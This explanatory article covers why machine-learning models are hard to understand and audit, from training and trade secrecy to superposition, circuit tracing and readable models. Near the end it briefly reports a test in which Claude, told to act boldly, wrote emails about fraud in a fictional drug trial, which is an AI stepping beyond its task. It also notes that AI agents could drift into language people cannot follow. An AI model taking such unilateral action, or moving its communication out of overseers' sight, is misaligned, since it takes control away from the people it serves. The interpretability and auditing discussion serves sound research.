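# Why people find it hard to understand and audit machine-learning systems

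## What does it mean to call a machine-learning system a black box?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs in which people supply examples and an automatic procedure derives the rules from them. Banks use it to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and social networks to order posts. The language models behind chatbots are also made this way. Each system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (an application form, an X-ray, a question) into an output (a score, a diagnosis, a paragraph of text).

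People call a machine-learning system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see, or cannot follow, what happens in between. Opacity is the general term for being unable to tell how a system reached its output. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Opacity is a practical problem because somebody usually has to act on the output, such as a judge given a risk score, a doctor given a suggested diagnosis, or an auditor looking for the system's faults.

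### How training produces a model

Suppose a bank wants to decide who gets a loan. A loan officer could write a rule by hand, such as refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. The rule may be poor, but the officer chose the threshold and can defend it or change it when an applicant complains.

The bank could instead fit a rule to its records of past loans, which show who repaid and who defaulted. An engineer picks a general formula and leaves some numbers in it blank, for instance:

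risk of default = b + w × (debt payments ÷ income)

The blanks b and w are the model's parameters, or weights, and a training procedure fills them in. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for doctors, describes how the computer gives every parameter a random starting value, makes predictions on the training data, calculates the error, shifts the parameters in some direction and calculates the error again. The error measure, or loss function, is zero when the output matches the recorded answer and rises as the difference between them grows. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for lay readers, compares training to hiking down a mountain at night. Each parameter is one coordinate of the hiker's position, and the loss is the height of the ground.

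Suppose that before a single training step b is 0.1 and w is 0.2, and that a borrower spent half her income on debt and then defaulted, so the right answer is 1. The formula gives 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the loss is the squared error, it is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The computer uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is −1.6 for b and −0.8 for w. It then moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its slope, by the size of the slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, b becomes 0.26 and w becomes 0.28. The formula now gives 0.40 for the same borrower, and the loss falls to 0.36. The computer repeats this many times over thousands of loans until the loss stops falling. It may stop at a point where the loss is lower than at nearby values but not the lowest possible.

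A person can still read the result when there are only two parameters. But someone had a reason for choosing 40 percent, whereas 0.28 is just the value that reduced the error on these records. Large language models have billions of such values. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that these systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. He also wrote that nobody knows at a precise level why a model produces certain words rather than others.

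### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity that people tend to confuse. A company or state may keep a system secret on purpose. The people it affects may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the system's optimisation over a very large number of dimensions may not match the way people reason, in which case neither disclosure nor mathematical training is enough to make it understandable.

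The best-known dispute over secrecy is the criminal case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors charged as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge's presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the defendant with data on a group of other people. Loomis was rated high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the judge cited them when he ruled out probation.

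Northpointe treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without seeing how it was calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that Loomis had seen the same copy as the judge, with his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, so he could have corrected a false entry. Their reasoning covers the input and the output but not the calculation between them. A defendant can confirm that he has 12 earlier arrests without learning whether the tool gives them a sensible weight. The justices did require that a score not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They also required every report containing a score to include a warning to the judge about the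 secrecy, the lack of a validation study on Wisconsin's own population, and studies that raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

European law gives companies less scope to keep their systems secret. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, holding that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The court added that an algorithm alone would not be an intelligible explanation, because the customer must be able to understand and challenge the decision.

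That second point concerns lack of skill, a source of opacity that teaching or a decent tool can overcome. The British system for allocating donor livers is a good example. Since 2018 a national score has ranked patients by their predicted survival with the liver on offer minus their predicted survival without it. The calculation uses 28 variables and consists of regression equations that a statistician can read term by term, but patients and doctors could not follow it. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, asked the health service for an explanation and was repeatedly told she would not understand. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of the score. She eventually found an online calculator built by a surgeon and his team, and used it to work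 out how heavily the score counted against younger people.

Publishing a secret system's code does not always explain its decisions. The social network Twitter, now X, released the code of its recommendation system in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the liver essay, examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The ranking depended on models trained on records of users' behaviour, and the code did not specify how to rank posts. Twitter withheld both the models and the records on privacy grounds, so an outsider could read every line of the code and still not find out why a particular post had reached a particular user. Likewise, the bank's published code would contain the loop that predicts, measures and adjusts, but not the values 0.26 and 0.28. Narayanan also points out that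 data matters much more than code, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

X has since gone further. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to publish all the code that determines which posts the site recommends, and the May 2026 release includes a small trained model that anyone can download and run. In its notes to that release, X (2026) says its engineers have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. The model estimates the probability of 15 actions, such as liking, replying to or reporting a post, and a formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The formula is easy to read, but the model comes as an archive of about three gigabytes. If most of that is parameters,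 at the usual two or four bytes each, it contains roughly a billion unlabelled numbers. Training adjusted them together to reduce an error, without requiring any one of them to stand for an idea such as "this user follows football".

Burrell described this mismatch, and full disclosure does not remove it. Some philosophers doubt that "opacity" is the right word for it. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* (2024) accepts that in one sense these networks are not opaque at all, and it separates opacity of inference from opacity of training. For the bank's model, the first concerns why this applicant received 0.40, and the second concerns why w ended up at 0.28. Anyone with the parameters can recompute every step of an output, but they still lack an account short enough to hold in mind and use.

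### Predicting a model, explaining it, and checking it

The purpose of such an account determines how good it has to be. A person may want to predict what a model will do, know why it did something, or know whether its output is right. They can do any one of these without the other two.

Meredith could predict her score with the online calculator without knowing the equations inside it, but she could not tell from the number whether the ranking was sound. If the bank turns down a loan applicant and its letter mentions a missed payment, she has a reason for the decision. If the letter gives no threshold, though, she cannot predict the result of her next application, and she does not know whether the bank judged her correctly. The bank does not know either, because it cannot observe whether she would have repaid a loan it never made. People can also confirm that an answer is correct without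 being able to explain it or predict the next one. If a model outputs two factors of a very large number, anyone can check them by multiplying, but they won't learn how the model found them or whether it will factor the next number correctly.

The European judges suggested that a company might tell a customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. This would help the customer predict the system's results a little and give part of the reason for the decision. But a customer who learns that a higher income would have secured the phone contract still has no evidence about whether he would have failed to pay €10 a month.

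### Four kinds of fault

Checking is harder than it sounds, because models go wrong in different ways and evidence that exposes one fault can miss another entirely.

A single wrong output is the simplest case. To find it, someone needs the right answer for that input, from a later outcome, a second test or a competent expert. One wrong refusal is little evidence about the bank's other decisions.

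A systematic error affects a whole class of cases, and each case may look reasonable on its own, so the evidence for such an error comes from comparing many cases across groups. The liver score counts survival only up to five years, because the developers had no readily available data on longer periods. A younger patient will probably survive much of that time without a transplant, so her predicted gain is small, even if a new liver would give her decades. A patient group pointed this out in 2015, before the score came into use. A different error affected patients with cancer. The equations predicted that they would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer, and for about three years patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The developers had fitted separate equations for the two groups, and according to Narayanan and colleagues,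 only a simulation of many patients could expose the problem.

A model fitted to one period's records can also malfunction later, losing accuracy as the population changes. This is why the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a further warning that risk tools need constant monitoring and re-norming. A test at launch cannot detect such a decline, so somebody has to repeat the same measurement at intervals and keep the earlier results for comparison.

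Situation-dependent behaviour appears only under particular conditions, such as a rare phrase in the input or a certain type of user, and average accuracy does not reveal it. If one input in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, a tester who tries 1,000 random inputs has less than one chance in ten of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. If the test set contains no such input, more testing of the same kind will not reveal the behaviour. The tester then has to vary the conditions deliberately or obtain white-box access, meaning permission to inspect the system's parameters and internal activity as well as its outputs.

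### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A person who receives a model's advice has a narrower task than an auditor, because they only have to accept or reject each piece as it arrives. They can fail by accepting wrong advice, which is called over-reliance, or by rejecting right advice, which is called under-reliance. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice they accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice they reject. If a model gives 100 pieces of yes-or-no advice and 80 are right, the first rate is calculated from the 20 wrong pieces and the second from the 80 right ones.

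| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Under-reliance is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. The person makes 80 correct decisions, accepting the model's advice 72 times when it was right and overruling it 8 times when it was wrong. The model alone would also have scored 80. So would someone who accepted everything, which means accuracy alone does not distinguish the first person from the second, whose over-reliance is 100 percent and under-reliance is zero.

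The two rates also apply to different numbers of decisions. A warning label that cut over-reliance from 60 to 40 percent would prevent 4 wrong decisions, but if it also made the person more suspicious in general and raised under-reliance from 10 to 20 percent, it would cause 8 new ones.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the model's, and the weight of advice is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the model's. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Both measures record how much the advice influenced people, but they don't show whether it helped unless the researcher separates right advice from wrong.

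Definitions of over-reliance also vary. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case only if the person was right at first and then switched to the model's wrong answer. Suppose the person in the table wrote down her own answers before seeing the advice. On the 20 pieces where the advice was wrong, she was right at first on 13 and switched to the model's answer on 5 of those. On the other 7, she had made the model's mistake on her own. Over-reliance by this definition is 5 out of 13, or 38 percent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a formula that divides those 5 cases by all cases where the person and the model first disagreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. If she also disagreed at first with the model on 27 of the 80 pieces where it was right, there were 40 disagreements, and over-reliance is 12.5 percent.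 The same behaviour can count as 60, 38 or 12.5 percent over-reliance, depending on the definition.

A good argument for the strict count is that advice can hardly have misled someone who had already made the same mistake. The broad count includes every wrong output that a person accepts, which is what matters to the patient or the defendant, and it doesn't require a record of the person's first answer. Of the 22 experiments, 20 recorded a first answer. Outside the laboratory, many people see the advice before forming their own view, and writing down an answer first may change how they treat the advice.

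## Why can't the programmers explain what their own model does?

The engineers who build a model struggle to explain its outputs even though they can see every parameter in it and know the mathematics. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the phrase "glass box" because researchers can see all the weights but do not yet know what they mean, as he explains in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. The difficulty has four sources, and a model can have some without the others.

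### Nobody wrote the rule

An engineer who trains a model chooses its architecture (a general formula with blanks), the training data and the error measure. Optimisation then fills in the blanks, which are the model's parameters. The engineer can defend each of her choices, but she did not choose the rule that the model applies to, for example, a loan applicant.

When an ordinary program gives a wrong output, a programmer can trace the calculation back to a line of code, find out why somebody wrote it, and correct it. She can trace a trained network's calculation too, but she will find millions of multiplications by numbers that nobody chose for a reason she could check. She also can't safely correct any one of those numbers, because it contributes to many other outputs.

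Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies the inner workings of language models at Anthropic, said on the podcast O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that this pushes researchers towards the methods of biology. They look for parts of the model that become active in certain contexts, then switch a part off to see whether a behaviour disappears. He said people use these methods to understand a mouse but would rarely use them on a program.

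The error measure provides an explanation of a sort: the bank's model predicts defaults because doing so reduced its error. But the same explanation applies to every model the bank could have trained on those records, so it doesn't identify which facts about an applicant this model uses.

### Inputs act in combination

In the bank's two-parameter formula, w gives the effect of debt on the risk score, and that effect is the same for everyone. Neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and most image recognition, do not work this way. They consist of many small units called artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

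Take two yes-or-no facts about an applicant, whether she missed a payment last year and whether she recently changed jobs, and write each as 1 or 0. A unit that computes ReLU(missed payment + new job − 1) outputs 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank's network contains this unit and calculates

risk = 0.1 + 0.1 × missed payment + 0.1 × new job + 0.5 × unit

A missed payment raises the risk score of an applicant with a steady job from 0.1 to 0.2, but it raises the score of an applicant with a new job from 0.2 to 0.8. An engineer therefore can't give a single number for how much missed payments count.

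With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 435 pairs that could interact like this, 4,060 groups of three, and 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations of all 30 answers. A bank's records of a million past loans cover at most a tenth of one percent of those combinations. A computer could still run the model on all of them, but a black-and-white picture eight pixels wide and eight high has 64 yes-or-no inputs, and trying every such picture at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

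The network applies the same parameters to every case instead of using a billion separate rules, so it can give an answer for a combination of inputs that was not in its training data. But units feed into later units, so the effect of one input may depend on all the others. An engineer can work out which change would have altered one applicant's score, but the same change may not affect another applicant's score.

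### One unit can respond to several unrelated things

An engineer could still make progress if each unit stood for something recognisable, as the one above stands for "missed payment and new job". Some units in image models do, but such units seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic.

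*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the leading explanation. A network may perform better if it represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has units. It can do this by storing each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern across several units, so that each unit is part of many patterns.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose a network has two units and has to record how much red, green and blue an input contains. Two units give it a flat plane, and the furthest apart that three directions can lie in a plane is 120 degrees. The activations (the units' values for a given input) are then:

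| Input | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pure red | 1 | 0 |
| Pure green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pure blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first unit responds to all three colours, so it is not a "red unit". If it shows −0.5, the input could be green or blue. Only the two units together identify the colour.

A later part of the network can recover the colour by measuring how far the pair of activations points along each of the three directions. For pure red, the results are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, leaving only red. If red and green are both fully present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the same procedure gives 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and 0 for blue, which are the right colours at half their true strength. If all three are fully present, the activations cancel to zero, so the network cannot distinguish white from black.

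The scheme therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If each colour appeared independently in one input out of 100, all three would coincide once in a million inputs. The network could then represent a third feature with almost no increase in average error, so a training procedure that only reduces average error would tend to produce this arrangement. Storing more features than there are units to hold them is called superposition.

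Elhage and her co-authors found that very small networks can store more features than they have units. Their networks had to store five features in two units. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of units. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a simplified model in which each feature is either on or off. They proved that, with the best-spaced directions, a network can identify every combination of active features as long as the number of active features stays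 below a limit that grows with the square root of the number of units.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Later work has found many signs of superposition in language models, although some features have more complicated shapes than a single direction. If the account is right, rare faults will be harder to find. Rare features seldom interfere with others, so training is least likely to give them their own units, and they may include the features behind behaviour that appears in one input out of 10,000.

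### Equally accurate models can behave differently

Even a complete description of one model would not explain why training produced that model and not another. Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on that test.

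One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate and the number of days a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the number of infectious days. A transmission rate of 0.4 with 5 infectious days gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and a rate of 0.3 with 10 days gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well, so which pair the optimisation finds depends on where it starts. Yet if the epidemic runs its course, the model predicts that about 15 percent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and 30 percent with the second.

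The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour's team trained 50 copies of a well-known image model on the same pictures with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random starting values and other chance events in training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. Even on the standard pictures, two copies gave different labels 16 percent of the time on average.

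The team then trained 100 versions of a language model that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. It also tested them on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person named by occupation, and measured how closely each version's gender associations followed the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others with nearly the same test score.

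Medical models showed a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting values, yet their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera test used only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference in spread this large.

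The copies differ in how strongly they show a bad habit, whereas they should all have learned it to the same degree if the training data had simply rewarded it. An engineer who has to explain why one model relies on gender more than another can say only that the random seed was different. The practical remedy is to test directly for the behaviour that matters, with new cameras or altered sentences.

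The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many good models of the same data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares how random starting values, the order of the training data and dropout (switching off random units during training) contribute to it. The number of almost equally good models each source produced was not directly related to how often those models' predictions conflicted. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) adds the choice of optimisation method as a cause, and notes that such near-equal models are common in credit, health care and criminal justice, where outcomes are partly random. A bank could therefore retrain its model with a new random seed and refuse different people, even though the model's accuracy stayed the same.

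### How researchers trace a model's steps

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes, in terms that people can follow. If the superposition hypothesis is right, they should look for the directions in which a network stores its features and pay less attention to single units. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find these directions.

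The researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point inside it. They train the autoencoder to convert each record into a much longer list of features and rebuild the record from that list. The training loss rises with the error in the rebuilt record and with the amount of feature activity. The penalty on activity pushes most features to zero on any given input. In the colour example, describing pure green takes two numbers along the two units' own axes but only one along a feature that points in the green direction, so the penalty favours the green direction. The researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, for example "Texas".

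A list of features does not show how the model gets from one to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024 that each feature from a sparse autoencoder usually combines a great many units, each with its own non-linear function, so the paths between features become too large to follow. They turned to transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding a single record. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into a method with six steps:

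1. They train a transcoder whose features imitate the layers that process information at each token (a word or piece of a word). The loss again combines accuracy with sparsity. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, they used up to 30 million features.
2. They put the features in place of the original units, which gives a "replacement model". On a smaller test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. The set left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence.
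3. For the one prompt they want to study, they add back the difference between the replacement and the original as unexplained error. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The output now matches exactly.
4. They draw a graph with an arrow from each active feature to the features it influences. The weight of an arrow is the activity of the first feature times the strength of the connection.
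5. They prune the graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning removes about nine in ten of the features and other nodes and gives up about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so a researcher sorts related ones into groups by hand.
6. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

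In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because changing the state produced the answer we would expect if it did.

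By the same researchers' own judgement, which they described as hard to quantify, their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. One gap is that the method copies the model's attention patterns, so the graph shows which information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. For many prompts, that is the main thing to explain. Anthropic's team has since extended the method to cover part of this gap.

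The graph can also show the wrong steps between input and output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests the method on a small artificial model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. This gave the right output but a false explanation, and the sparsity penalty encouraged the error. There were early signs of the same problem in real language models. The error would tend to hide a step like "Texas" rather than invent one, so it casts little doubt on the Dallas result. But it means a simple-looking graph is weak evidence that the model's reasoning was simple.

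### The position in late 2026

Much of this work still depends on people reading graphs and labelling features, and large models have too many features for that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this reliance on human labour the field's most pressing problem and predicts that automated tools will take over much of the work.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, thinks neural networks look opaque largely because researchers have had poor tools and too little imagination, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In an October 2026 essay, he re-examined a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. He concluded that it detects pointed objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's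 shell.

Cammarata then turned to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7 percent of them. With current AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is over what "one main meaning" leaves out. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that a neuron that detects pointed objects could play a quite different role in combination with another neuron. Both can be right, since a neuron can have a main meaning and still take part in patterns that its label doesn't cover. But a person looking for a hidden fault needs to know about those patterns, and neither the label nor the 70 percent figure helps much with them.

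Guide Labs, an AI company, instead built the concepts in from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that tools such as sparse autoencoders explain a model that nobody trained to be explainable, so a feature may help to rebuild an activation without playing any part in the model's computation. Their model, Steerling-8B, must pass its predictions through a layer that contains more than 33,000 labelled concepts. Its average benchmark performance comes within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The loss in performance did not grow as they made their models larger. Some of each prediction still goes through an unlabelled channel, and eight billion parameters is small by current standards, so the result does not settle whether the most capable models could work this way.

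Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in 2026 that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that one of their main concerns is "operational opacity", which occurs when AI systems design and refine other AI systems, making the results harder for people to explain even when they can see them. Engineers can still explain why they chose a particular architecture, data or error measure, but they may no longer know the reasons if they leave those choices to an AI system. A second form, "interactional opacity", could arise if AI agents that communicate with one another drift away from language that people understand.

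Horvitz and West consider partial understanding useful if it reveals risks early, and they do not think people must understand every parameter. They want AI systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations people can examine. They warn about a trend but do not measure how much understanding people have lost. They also raise the possibility that people will gradually stop wanting to understand these systems, which better tools would not fix.

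### Is "black box" an exaggeration?

Some critics think that calling AI a "black box" encourages people to stop asking how it works. Justin Grandinetti argued this in *AI and Society* in 2026. According to OwnYourAI's summary of his paper, talk of black boxes and of AI as awe-inspiring obscures the technology and leads to a lack of critical scrutiny. He responds by going through the code of machine-learning models, using linear regression and decision trees as examples.

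The bank's first formula and a small decision tree are among the easiest models to understand. The formula is a linear regression, and the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Neither has units with mixed meanings, and a basic linear regression has no interactions between inputs. Anyone who calls such a model unknowable is mistaken or has something to hide. But being able to read a model doesn't necessarily make its mistakes easier to spot.

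Programmers may be able to read every weight in a linear model and still be unable to tell from the data which inputs it should use. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so the researchers could swap one for another with almost no effect on accuracy for British people in the test set. For people outside that group, accuracy varied much more from model to model, and accuracy for British people did little to predict which models would do well.

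The point about code applies less to large networks, whose behaviour depends mostly on parameters that are not in the code, as with Twitter's 2023 release. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes narrow applications with only minor opacity from neural networks, which it describes as opaque "in practice and in principle". "In practice" is fair for most outputs of most large models, but "in principle" seems too strong, because researchers in the Dallas experiment identified a step inside a large network, changed it, and got the result they expected.

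Critics of the "black box" label make a stronger case when they look beyond the parameters. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers told Claude to act boldly in service of its values, after which it wrote emails about fraud in an imaginary drug trial. The instructions explain much of that behaviour, and anyone can read them. Organisations that use a model also make decisions about it that people can understand without interpreting its parameters. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* discusses nH Predict, an algorithm that the US insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation. Reporters at the health news site STAT found that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predictions. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it disclosed,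 until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over its policies, training materials and employee performance records.

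## Does a model that people can read make its mistakes easier to see?

The best-known evidence that a readable model makes its mistakes easier to see comes from a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s. Researchers were training models to predict a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Their most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate model consisted of rules that anyone could read, and one of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

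In a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, said the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma so dangerous when combined with pneumonia that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The training data listed each patient's condition and outcome but not the treatment in between, so the benefit of intensive care appeared in the model as a benefit of asthma. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients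 with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

The project's logistic regression (a weighted sum of facts about the patient, converted into a probability) had learned the same pattern, and the team could correct it by changing one weight. The neural networks had almost certainly learned it too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team knew ways to repair a network for asthma but rejected the networks because it could not tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have advised sending them home. The team chose logistic regression even though it was much less accurate on one of the datasets. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86 percent of the time on that dataset, compared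 with 77 percent for logistic regression (a measure called the AUC).

Caruana and his co-authors later went back to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with a kind of model designed to be both accurate and readable. It adds up separate terms:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can view each f as a curve, or as a coloured map if it combines two facts. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10 percent chance of death. The age curve runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over, so if every other f is zero, age moves the predicted chance of death from 8 to 14 percent. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and two methods that are much harder to read (0.846 and 0.849).

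The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had not recognised those two, even though it had readable models. An odd heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates had been entered as zero. An expert who distrusts a term in the model can delete it or redraw its curve.

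But people can't tell whether a rule is a mistake just by reading it, because that depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients already receive. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are readable from the start, rather than rely on explanations added to opaque ones.

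Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on structured data (tables with naturally meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests). In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

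Her main example is COMPAS, the secret risk score in the Loomis case. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

- aged 18 to 20 and male
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data it is about as accurate as COMPAS and makes both kinds of error at similar rates. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

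share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most possible lists, because searching them all would take far too long. It found the best list in under a minute.

A defendant can dispute this model's use of age and sex, and a judge can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin writes that COMPAS ignores this too, but many judges may not know it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter each fact wrongly 1 percent of the time, 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error.

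Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternative is. She concedes that readable models can take more computation and expert time, that a company can hardly make money from a model with only three rules, and that an overly broad ban could discourage useful work.

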